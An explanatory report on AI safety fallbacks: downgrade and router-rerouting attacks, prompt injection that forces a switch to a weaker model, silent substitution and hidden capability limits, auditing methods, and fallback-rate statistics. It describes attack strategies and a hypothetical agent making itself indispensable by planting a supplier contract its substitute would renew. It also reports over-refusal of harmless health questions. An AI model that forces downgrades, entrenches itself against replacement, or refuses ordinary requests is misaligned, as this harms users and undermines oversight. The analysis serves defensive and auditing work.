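Browsers had a similar weakness in 2014. Browsers and web servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which replaced an older one called SSL. Some older servers could not handle newer versions of the protocol, so browsers retried failed connections with older versions, going back as far as SSL 3.0.

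*This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014) described a flaw that Google researchers had found in SSL 3.0, a protocol then nearly 18 years old. The flaw let an attacker on the network work out the contents of encrypted traffic. Browsers retried failed connections with older protocol versions, so the attacker could make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, even if both the browser and the server supported a newer version.

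Möller recommended a signal that Moeller and Langley (2015), in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, later set out as a standard. It works like this:

1. When a browser retries with an older version, it marks the attempt as a fallback.
2. A server that understands the mark compares the version on offer with the newest one it supports.
3. If the server supports a newer version, the fallback was unnecessary, and the server rejects the connection with an alert.
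4. If the server has nothing newer, the connection goes ahead.

The alert does not prove an attack, because a network glitch can cause the same needless fallback. The signal protects a connection only if both sides use it. But Chrome and Google's servers had used it since February 2014 without compatibility problems, while removing the fallback to SSL 3.0 would break some websites. Google still planned to remove SSL 3.0 from its products. RFC 8996, the standard that retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1, later made Moeller and Langley's signal obsolete.

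Model fallback has the same weakness if an attacker can cause the failure that triggers a switch to the less protected option. The closest equivalent to the signal would be to pass the first check's flag to the substitute's own check. In the first invented example, 1% of all requests were harmful, but 32% of the flagged ones were. Without the flag, the substitute's check would start from the 1% and badly underestimate the danger. Passing the flag on would probably mean more refusals for the 198 people whose flagged requests were harmless.

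The victim of the browser downgrade was the user, whereas someone who misuses an AI model is both the user and the attacker. If the substitute is less capable, forcing a switch normally gets that person less help, as the developer intended. The attacker benefits when the substitute is easier to manipulate and can still do the harmful task, as older models could with the vulnerabilities in the June 2026 bypass report.

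### Forced switches between language models

Most of the evidence on forced switches between models comes from *routers*, which send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Even without an attacker, routers can send harmful prompts to the less safe model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested several routers on harmful prompts and found that most of the prompts went to Mistral 7B, a weak model that is easy to jailbreak, and only a few went to GPT-4o.

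*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker could increase the share of harmful answers by adding text to prompts. It tested four routers on 250 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. Each router normally sent about half of the prompts to each model. On the most vulnerable router, the added text raised Mixtral's share of the prompts to 96%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. On the other three, the best attack raised the share of harmful answers by 7 to 14 percentage points.

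Almost all of the harm from the attack on the most vulnerable router came from changing which model answered. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% of the prompts and GPT-4o to about 10%, so sending 96% of the prompts to Mixtral and the rest to GPT-4o should produce harmful answers to about 73%.

An attacker who wants a router to send requests to the weaker model has to aim for that, because disturbing the router at random does not achieve it. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), attackers without knowledge of the router tried to push requests toward the stronger model, and on average only 1.2% of requests moved to the weaker one instead. Some attempts to target the weaker model also failed in tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

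These routers choose a model by difficulty, while the fallbacks in Claude and Codex respond to signs of danger and use substitutes that also have safety training. The rise from 43% to 73% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in those products. Prompt injection is the more plausible danger for them, because a hostile web page could trigger the flag that switches to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. The router studies did not test this attack.

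### Learning from visible switches

Honest users need a notice when another model has answered, but an attacker can use that notice to tell which attempts the check caught. Anthropic's automated attacker had similar feedback when it tested Fable 5.1.

Feedback about routing often helps attackers, but not always. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared attackers who could see a router's scores with attackers who knew nothing about the router. On the most vulnerable router, the rate of harmful answers reached 73% with the scores and 64% without them. Seeing the scores also helped on two other routers, but on the fourth the rate was higher without them (51%) than with them (40%). A visible switch reveals less than a score, since it shows only which side of the threshold a request fell on.

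Attackers can benefit from knowing which model will answer. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested agents that encountered hidden instructions in tool results. Attackers who knew they were facing GPT-5.4 could choose instructions that the model noticed 19.6 percentage points less often. This worked only on GPT-5.4, because the other models' detection rates were already too low to fall further.

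The researchers then used logged runs to estimate what would happen if a system relied on this kind of recognition to decide when to switch to a fallback model. The same attack raised the estimated harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others. So to judge such an attack, a developer has to measure what the fallback model does after the switch, as well as how often the switch happens.

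Hiding the switch would give attackers less to learn from, but would also leave honest users in the dark about who had answered them.

### When the primary model plans around the substitute

The primary model may also be the attacker. Shah and colleagues point out that falling back to a safer but less capable agent works only if that agent can take over where the first one stopped. A highly capable agent might run a company in a way that a weaker one could not continue or even safely wind down. If the capable agent intends to do something harmful later, it has a reason to make itself indispensable, because people will then hesitate to replace it.

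Shah and colleagues suggest periodic drills in which the safe fallback takes over for a while, because a Simplex-style calculation cannot yet show whether it would cope.

If an agent ran the hospital's network, the staff could have the substitute run it for one day each month and see what stopped working. At the earlier average scores of 80 for the primary model and 76 for the substitute, this would lower average quality over the month by about 0.13 points. The staff time needed to supervise the drill and deal with any problems would probably be a bigger drawback.

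Drills do not help against the planning that Shah and colleagues warn about, in which the primary model's plan depends on the substitute taking over and acting predictably. Suppose the agent is trying to make the hospital depend on a particular supplier, and can predict that the substitute will renew any existing contract. The agent could sign a short contract with that supplier before it is replaced, and the substitute would renew it without any bad intent.

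Shah and colleagues therefore favour combining replacement with an audit of what the primary model was trying to do. In the example, an auditor who looked only at the flagged action might miss the contract, so the audit would also have to cover the agent's earlier work. This risk remains theoretical, but developers cannot remove it just by choosing a substitute that behaves well.

### Defences and their costs

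Only some of the available defences have published test results:

| Defence | Main risk | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the substitute | Downgrade | More refusals of harmless requests | Tests of broader checks, but not of this exact use |
| A detector for text that forces a switch | Downgrade | Some false positives | Tests on known attacks |
| Spare capacity for the substitute | Overload | Computers that are usually idle | Advice only |
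| Rate limits | Overload and probing | Delays for honest heavy users | In use, without published results |
| Charging for some refusals | Probing | Honest users pay for some of the check's mistakes | In use, without published results |
| Review of repeated flags | Probing | Staff time, privacy and wrongly restricted accounts | In use, without published results |
| Drills | A primary model that makes itself indispensable | Weaker answers during the drill | Proposal only |

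Separate checks matter because a downgrade attack succeeds only if the substitute gives the harmful answer. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) offers indirect evidence that broader checking helps. In its tests, attackers could evade some checks by moving harmful content into images, and a check that also covered images removed this weakness. But the broader check refused more harmless requests, which gives attackers more ways to cause needless flags.

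In tests, the detector that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built for routers caught over 99% of known attacks and flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. On a service with a million requests a day, a false-positive rate of 2.5% would mean about 25,000 needless flags daily. The developer would have to decide whether forced switches were common enough to justify that. New attacks may also differ from those in the tests.

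Defences against forced false positives look worse. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two methods that made their attack less effective, but the check then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, at least 97% of the requests such a check flags are harmless. Protecting the templates and files that go into a request is probably better, and Zhang, Xiong and Mao recommend ordinary protection against hacking and phishing.

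Spare capacity limits the damage when prevention fails, but it can be expensive. The hypothetical service with a million daily requests normally gets about 20 flags a minute. If an attack raised the trigger rate to 84%, as with the marked digits, the substitute would face more than 580 requests a minute. Few developers will keep 29 times their normal fallback capacity idle. Limiting each account's use of the substitute would stop one attacker from using up its capacity, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who plants text in many people's files.

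Anthropic says it charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It limits the charge to subjects where, as of September 2026, it measured few false positives. This excludes cybersecurity, where honest users would presumably be charged for more mistaken refusals.

Short refused requests cost little. At Fable 5's input price of $10 per million tokens, a refused request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents, so 1,000 attempts cost $4. A biologist whose 100,000-token file is flagged once pays $1, as much as an attacker pays for 250 short attempts. The charge may discourage automated searches that send millions of requests, but it is unlikely to stop a patient attacker who sends a few hundred.

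Reviewing accounts with repeated flags makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying. Suppose finding a gap takes 400 attempts, 100 of them draw flags, and the developer suspends an account after ten flags. The attacker then needs ten accounts, which is an obstacle if each one requires proof of identity. But a security engineer whose harmless work draws one flag a day would also be suspended after ten days.

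An attacker could exploit account reviews by planting text in another person's files, so that the person's account collects flags until the developer restricts it. Under the earlier Codex design, the victim would then get the weaker model for every request. To prevent this, reviewers need to check whether the flagged text came from the user or from a document the system retrieved before the restriction takes effect.

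## Silent and announced substitution

Visible switches give attackers useful feedback, so a developer may want to hide them. But then honest users don't know which model they are relying on. OpenAI has faced public anger for switching models without telling users, and Anthropic for planning to secretly weaken some of a model's answers.

### What the user can find out

A switch is *announced* if the product notifies the user each time it happens, as Claude's apps do. It is *discoverable* if the product gives no notice but the user can find out, for example by asking the chatbot or reading the model field in an API response. It is *silent* if the user has no practical way to find out. The same switch can be discoverable for one person and silent for another. The developer of the hospital's software can see in the API response that Opus 4.8 answered, but the administrator sees only what the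 developer chose to display.

A company can also secretly weaken the primary model's answer, for example by adding an instruction to leave out useful details. The primary model still writes the answer, so the name on it is correct. A rule that every answer must name the model that wrote it would stop silent substitution but would not stop a company from secretly weakening answers.

### ChatGPT in September 2025

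In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o found that a different model was answering some of their messages. This happened because OpenAI had begun testing a router for sensitive and emotional topics. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Nick Turley compared the routing to the existing practice of sending questions that need more thought to a reasoning model.

Users could discover the switch by asking ChatGPT which model was active, but they first had to suspect a switch. The system also chose a model for each message separately, so users who asked might learn only which model was answering that question, not which one had answered their previous message.

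According to The Decoder, OpenAI first presented this routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but Turley's description was much broader. A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model, which users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness also went to this model. Another model seemed to handle messages that might be requests for something illegal.

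Paying subscribers were especially angry. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reports that they could not turn the routing off, and quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and a model picker that had become "UI theater". Other critics found the system patronising, or thought it blurred the distinction between protecting children and restricting everyone.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for switching models when someone was in crisis, since clinicians who compared the two found fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That doesn't justify rerouting harmless messages or explain why users weren't notified. A prominent safety warning might upset a distressed person, but a small label with the model's name probably wouldn't. OpenAI was more open about switches in its later designs for Codex.

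### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, page 13 of the 319-page system card described an exception to the visible switches. If a request was aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, Anthropic would make Fable's help less effective without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which gives three examples of how:

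- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

The fine-tuning method is close to substitution, because a model with altered weights is arguably a different model. However, Anthropic stated that Fable would not fall back to another model.

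Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. People reacted within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected some of the responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier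 research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Understanding AI reports that Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday evening. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that these requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal.

The critics objected separately to restricting this kind of help and to hiding the restriction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, thought Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if the motive was partly commercial, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Howard's objection about power applies almost as much to the visible switch as to the hidden limits, so the reversal did little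 to address it.

### The argument for secrecy

Anthropic explained why it had chosen hidden safeguards in a statement that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People can probe a visible safeguard, because they learn each time whether it caught them.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand probing, and building one that does takes time.
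3. A hidden safeguard faces less of this pressure, so it can target a narrower set of requests.
4. Narrower targeting means few false positives and an earlier release.

The link between probing and false positives is plausible. Fable's visible checks had a wide safety margin partly to guard against jailbreaks, and Anthropic warned after the reversal that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Some honest researchers probably got worse service because of the change.

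But secrecy gives less protection against probing than the argument suggests, at least for AI development. A company that asks Fable for a faster training program can run the program and time it. It can also give the same tasks to Opus 4.8 and compare the results. If Fable is far ahead on ordinary code but no better on training code, the company has good reason to suspect a hidden limit. This takes longer than reading a notice, but unlike a student with one question, the competitors that Anthropic most wanted to slow down have the staff and computers to do it.

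Silent substitution should work better where answers are hard to verify, as with a laboratory procedure that takes months to try. An attacker might waste those months, but so might an honest scientist whose request the check flagged by mistake. The weakened procedure could also be dangerous.

A hidden check can also do more total harm than a visible one even if it produces fewer false positives, because each hidden mistake can do more harm. In the earlier invented example, a harmless user lost 3 points by getting the substitute's answer. If a visible check makes 100 such mistakes, honest users lose 300 points. A hidden check that makes only 10 mistakes does more harm than that if users lose over 30 points each time, which is easy to imagine if a researcher spends a week on a training run that a deliberately weakened answer has spoiled. With a notice, the researcher could have asked another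 model or a colleague on the first day.

### Consent and payment

The simplest objection to silent substitution is that the user chose one model and got something else. A company can reply that it warned everyone in a published policy, as Anthropic did on page 13 of its system card. People who read a general warning can decline the product, but they still can't tell whether a particular answer is affected, which they need to know before relying on it.

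The price difference makes the objection stronger. At launch, Fable 5 cost twice as much as the current Opus models, so a silent switch billed at Fable's price would charge the user double the substitute's rate. Billing at the lower rate would be fairer, but an itemised bill would then reveal the switch. With Fable's hidden limits, by contrast, customers would have received the model they paid for but with reduced ability, and no obvious price adjustment would have corrected that.

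Selling access to a named model and quietly delivering a cheaper one could also break ordinary rules against misleading customers, even if no law mentions model substitution. This would depend largely on the country, what the company advertised, and whether the contract reserves a right to switch. Even if a company must describe its product honestly, it may not have to label every answer.

### Corrupted research and errors nobody can appeal

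Critics also worried that hidden limits would spoil academic benchmarks. An effect on 0.03% of traffic would hardly move an average score, but a study of how much Fable speeds up AI development would consist largely of requests whose answers Anthropic meant to weaken. The study would underestimate the model, and anyone who used it to judge how fast AI might improve itself would repeat the error. When the switch is visible, testers can at least report the affected tasks separately, as several did with Fable 5's fallbacks.

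A notice also lets people find and report mistakes. When Fable 5 flagged "What is protein?" the day after its release, the Understanding AI journalist who asked could see that something had gone wrong, and by the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. If Fable had instead given a slightly poor explanation, nobody would have known there was a false positive to fix, and the developer might have taken the lack of complaints as evidence that its hidden check was accurate.

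Silent substitution can make users distrust even the answers that were left unaltered. Suppose an AI researcher gets 1,000 answers, of which the company weakens 50, and 10% of the other 950 are poor for ordinary reasons. The company deliberately weakened about a third of the resulting 145 poor answers, but the researcher can't tell which. Lambert similarly wrote that it was impossible to trust Fable for work on building models. The visible switch removed that uncertainty, though Lambert wrote after the reversal that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

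### Whether a vague notice would be enough

A company might try to protect both interests with a vague notice, such as one saying that another model answered but not why. This gives honest users most of what they need. They know to check the answer and can try a different model, and people running benchmarks can count the switch.

Leaving the category out of the notice does much less to stop probing. An attacker rewording a request mainly wants to know whether the latest version got through, and even a vague notice reveals that. The omission hides something only when a request could plausibly have triggered several checks. It also makes a false positive harder to appeal, since a biologist might not know whether to apply for biology access or cybersecurity access.

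An even vaguer notice, such as a label on every conversation stating that a second model *may* have answered, would be useless to attackers and users alike. A delayed notice is more promising. If the company reported at the end of each day that it had switched three of a user's 40 answers, an attacker would learn more slowly, although they could recover some of the speed by sending variations in batches. Researchers could discard the affected results if the report identified them. But the hospital administrator needs the notice with the answer, to decide this afternoon whether the patch worked.

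For ordinary products, the case for telling users immediately about a substitution and naming the model seems strong. Keeping the check's details secret is easier to defend, because users can judge an answer without knowing the check's threshold or the exact features it looks for.

### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

If a company doesn't disclose a switch, outsiders can try to detect it from the answers. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give any name.

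Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison between two collections of text. One comes from the service under suspicion and the other from a trusted copy of the model. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, with about ten answers per prompt from each source. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If $k$ is this similarity, $P$ the trusted source and $Q$ the service, the distance between them is

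$$D(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(P,P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Q,Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P,Q)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of answers from the same source, and the third compares answers across sources. If both sources are the same model, the terms cancel. The researchers then simulate how large the distance gets by chance and raise an alarm only if the measured distance is unusually large by comparison.

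A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real difference. The median power was 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model to save money. For complete swaps between models, power was 100% except between some members of the Llama family, where it was about 75%. The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, so it could in principle catch some kinds of secret weakening.

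Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the services differed from the versions Meta released. Compression or a software error can cause such a difference, so it doesn't prove that a provider used another model. But some of the gaps were as large as those between entirely different models.

Audits from 2026 found more direct signs of deception. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found silent substitutions among ten companies that resell access to many models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked endpoints from unofficial resellers and found that about 46% failed a test of the model's identity. One advertised as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. The study also ran the test by Gao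 and colleagues, but warned that passing it does not prove that the service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Resellers are relatively easy to audit because their answers can be compared with those of the original developer's service, which acts as a trusted reference. *KBF* (2026) made this comparison using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions it tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. The method wouldn't have helped a ChatGPT user in September 2025, because the official service itself was switching models.

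### Why occasional switches are harder to detect

A safety fallback replaces only some answers. Suppose a service uses the substitute $R$ for a share $\epsilon$ of requests and the named model $P$ for the rest. The average features of its answers then move only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from $P$ to $R$. The distance above is a squared quantity, so

$$D(P,Q_\epsilon) = \epsilon^2\,D(P,R)$$

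With 10% substitution, the signal is 1% as large as with a complete swap. The number of answers needed to detect substitution grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of answers substituted. If 250 answers are just enough to detect a complete swap, detecting 10% substitution would take about 25,000.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that substitution is hard to detect because outsiders can usually only send queries and read the answers. Its revised abstract calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", in part because statistical tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. A provider can also recognise an auditor's prompts and send those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is harder to recognise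 because it avoids conspicuous query patterns, but the test needs a local copy of the model.

Later work has improved the odds by looking for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the named model on their own machines and measure how surprising each returned answer is to it. For an answer with $L$ tokens, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

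where $s_t$ is how surprising the token at position $t$ is, $H_t$ is how surprising the model's own choice would be on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. The method first adjusts for the randomness setting, which honest providers choose differently. It then counts answers with a score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

With 200 requests, the method detected the main substitutes at these rates:

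| Named model and length of answer | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Versions of the tests by Gao and Zhu that allowed for the same range of honest settings detected nothing on short answers with 10% substitution. The new method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest services. However, in one realistic case, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release running on the developer's own platform and writing long answers, its detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 25% substitution. The method also raised an alarm in 79% to 99% of audits of a service that openly added its own hidden instructions, so a changed prompt can also cause an alarm, even without a different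 model.

The method requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-5. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) avoids this by asking the model for random numbers. Each language model deviates from randomness in its own way, so the answers work as a fingerprint. In a test of how well this evidence separated honest services from those that mixed in another model, typical pairs of models needed about 64 queries at 5% substitution, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Halving the share doubles the number of queries, a much smaller increase than under the squared relationship above.

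Those counts are optimistic for an actual audit, which must set its false-alarm rate in advance. With 80 queries, the version meant for real use caught 85% of cases at 30% substitution, but only 30% at 10% substitution and 11% at 5%. These rates also exclude 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them closely related models whose fingerprints were too similar, as may be true of Fable and Opus.

### Switches that depend on the topic

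Both kinds of test usually assume that a provider picks requests to replace at random, but a safety check picks them by content. A request for random digits will almost never set off a check for cybersecurity or emotional distress. An auditor could send any number of these requests and still not detect that a service reroutes every message about grief.

Sampling ordinary requests isn't much better. If a hidden limit affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated, 200 randomly chosen requests have about a 6% chance of including an affected answer. An auditor would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance, and one odd answer among them wouldn't prove that the limit exists.

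An auditor would do better to guess the topic and test it directly. They could write each programming task in two versions that require the same engineering, one for training a language model and one for training a weather model. If the unrestricted model passes 80% of tasks and the weakened one 60%, about 80 tasks of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The language-model version might be harder, so the auditor should also run both versions on models without the suspected limit.

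A statistical audit requires someone to suspect the right topic, and no such audit exposed either of the disputed practices. ChatGPT users reacted to answers that seemed different, and Anthropic described the hidden limits in its own document.

Information that the service returns with an answer can help detect a substitution. Lin and colleagues hold a 25-turn conversation and record how many tokens the service reports as *cached*, meaning it has already processed them and can reuse the work. Changing models resets the cache, so a sudden drop in cached tokens mid-conversation may reveal a switch. An auditor could introduce a sensitive topic at a known turn and watch for the drop, but this works only if the provider reports the number honestly.

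### Asking the provider for proof

Cai and colleagues also consider trusted hardware, which could be used to confirm which model is running. Cryptographic proofs are another option, but they have been very slow. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) reduce the burden in *IMMACULATE* by checking only a small fraction of requests, which lowered the service's throughput by less than 1%.

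Checking a small fraction of requests can be enough to detect frequent substitution. If an auditor checks a random 1% of requests and each check is reliable, a provider that secretly replaces 300 answers has about a 95% chance of being caught at least once. However, the chance that the auditor checked any particular replaced answer is only 1%. The proof would also have to cover the exact text that went into the model. Otherwise, a company could add an instruction that made the answer worse and still truthfully prove that Fable wrote it.

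## Measuring and reporting substitution rates

Outsiders can rarely detect switches that depend on the topic, so most public knowledge of how often they happen comes from developers. A developer may publish a single "fallback rate", but the term can refer to several measures, whose values can differ more than fiftyfold in the same product.

### Six rates from one log

Suppose 200 people use the hospital's software in a month. They start 1,000 sessions (a session is one conversation or one agent run) and send 20,000 requests, 20 of which are harmful. The check flags 60 requests, 51 of them harmless. The flags occur in 50 sessions and affect 30 people. Each flag switches the session to the substitute model for ten answers, so the substitute writes 600 answers.

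| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 60 / 20,000 requests | 0.3% |
| Substituted share | 600 / 20,000 answers | 3% |
| Share of sessions affected | 50 / 1,000 sessions | 5% |
| Share of users affected | 30 / 200 users | 15% |
| Share of harmless requests flagged | 51 / 19,980 harmless requests | 0.26% |
| Harmless share of flags | 51 / 60 flags | 85% |

Engineers reserving capacity for the substitute and anyone estimating the loss of usefulness need the substituted share. The hospital's managers may care more about how many of their staff encountered a substitution. The last two rows are easy to confuse because people call both false positives. For the same 51 mistakes, a developer could report a false positive rate of 0.26% or say that 85% of its flags were false positives.

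The first two rates also differ when nobody has configured a fallback. Every flag then produces a refusal, so the substituted share is zero no matter how often the check flags something.

### How session length changes the figure

If each request has an independent chance $q$ of a flag, the share of $n$-request sessions with at least one flag is

$$S = 1-(1-q)^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1-(1-S)^{1/n}$$

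Suppose a developer reports that 5% of sessions contain a flag. If a typical session has 10 requests, the check flags about 0.5% of requests. If it has 100, the check flags about 0.05%. The same per-session rate is therefore consistent with per-request rates that differ tenfold.

If substitutions occur independently, a rate of 0.5% per request affects about 5% of 10-request chats but about 87% of agent sessions with 400 requests. Agents easily make that many requests, since each step of a task can be a separate request. In practice, flags cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects, so the share of sessions affected is probably lower than these figures.

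The substituted share also grows with session length, because one early flag can move every later request to the substitute. If each request has a 0.5% chance of being flagged and a switch lasts for the rest of the session, the substitute would write about 57% of all answers in 400-request sessions.

A lasting switch also distorts the measured trigger rate, because later requests never reach the primary model's check. In these 400-request sessions, the check flags 0.5% of the requests it evaluates but only 0.22% of all requests. A developer who divides flags by total requests would report less than half the true rate.

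A product with both short and long sessions can have a low percentage of sessions with a substitution but a high percentage of substituted answers. For example, a product might have 990 chats of 10 requests and 10 agent runs of 400, where each request has a 0.4% chance of being flagged and a flag switches that request and the rest of the session to the substitute. On average, 47 of the 1,000 sessions contain a flag, so the developer could truthfully advertise a rate under 5%. But the substitute writes about 16% of all answers, and nine tenths of those are in the agent runs.

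The share of users affected is even harder to work out from the share of sessions. Suppose everyone has 20 sessions a month and 5% of sessions contain a flag. If the flags fall at random, about 64% of users will have at least one flagged session that month, but if they are concentrated among users whose every session is flagged, only 5% will.

### A study of 500 health questions

The most detailed independent measurement concerns questions about health. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, a peer-reviewed paper in the journal JMIR AI, tested Fable 5 from June 9 to 12, the few days between its release and its suspension. The procedure was simple:

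1. The researchers took the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 health questions that people search for online.
2. They typed each question once into the Claude web app, in a new conversation with default settings.
3. Two reviewers separately recorded whether a notice of a switch appeared before any answer. They disagreed on 26 questions, and a third reviewer decided those.

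Fable 5 passed 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before answering and answered 236 in full. A safety interruption cut off its answers to the other 21 partway through, so the safeguards intervened in 264 cases (52.8%). The researchers worry more about the interrupted answers, because a patient might read half of a medical explanation without the qualification that usually follows.

The rate varied a great deal by topic:

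| Topic | Switched before answering |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Other or general | 95 of 223 (43%) |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The data show that topics differ, but some of these groups are too small to rank the topics exactly. For mental health, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 49%.

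The switch rate also varied by type of question, from 63% for questions about how serious a disease is or how it will develop, to 50% for requests for a definition, to under 2% for questions about diagnosis or treatment. Of the 54 questions containing the word "cured", 47 triggered a switch, as did 21 of the 22 containing "survive". Fable 5 answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?", but the same question about low blood pressure triggered a switch.

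*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* does not establish whether the check reacted to disease vocabulary or to danger. Nobody had independently judged whether the questions were harmless, and questions with different wording usually also asked about different things. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to reword the same question and try it again. An earlier abstract of the study said roughly that the check reacted to vocabulary instead of danger, but the published paper is more careful.

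The researchers also gave the questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 218 of the 243 that Fable 5 had passed on. This is some evidence that most of those were harmless. But Gemini declined 95 of the 500 questions, and Fable 5 had passed on only 25 of those. Because the two systems screened out largely different questions, agreement with Gemini is a weak standard for deciding which flags were mistakes.

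Alphabetical order is a poor way to draw a sample, because questions that start with the same words tend to be of the same type. Questions about severity and prognosis made up 32% of the sample but 13% of the full collection. This imbalance made little difference to the results. Adiniaev and colleagues got 48.8% when they reweighted the results to match the full collection by question type, and 47.5% when they reweighted by topic.

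Two other limits are more serious. The study didn't record what Opus 4.8 did with the questions, so it measures the trigger rate but not how many people got a poor answer or none. It also covers only the check as it stood during those four days in June.

### Why 48.6% and under 5% can both be right

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Adiniaev and colleagues warn that this figure is not directly comparable with their 48.6%, partly because theirs counts prompts and Anthropic's counts sessions. But they put each question in a new conversation, so their rate per session is also 48.6%. Longer sessions would probably have raised it. The difference in units therefore can't explain the gap.

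The difference in subject can probably explain the gap between the two rates. If sessions like those in the study make up a share $h$ of all sessions, they add $0.486h$ to the overall rate. If no other sessions were flagged, the total would stay under 5% as long as $h$ was below about 10%. A share that small is plausible for a model that many people use for programming and office work.

Anthropic's settings would also lead one to expect a high rate on health questions. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Given that, it is perhaps surprising that about half of the health questions got through.

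Anthropic published the 5% figure on the day of release and attributed it to "early data", which must have come mostly from before the public started using the model. The early users may have asked about different things. The announcement doesn't define a session or give separate rates for topics or products. It also treats triggered safeguards and fallbacks as the same thing, saying both that safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions and that over 95% of sessions involve no fallback. In the API, where refusal is the default, a session can be flagged without a fallback.

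### The August 2026 reductions

In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology check. It rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to flag, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

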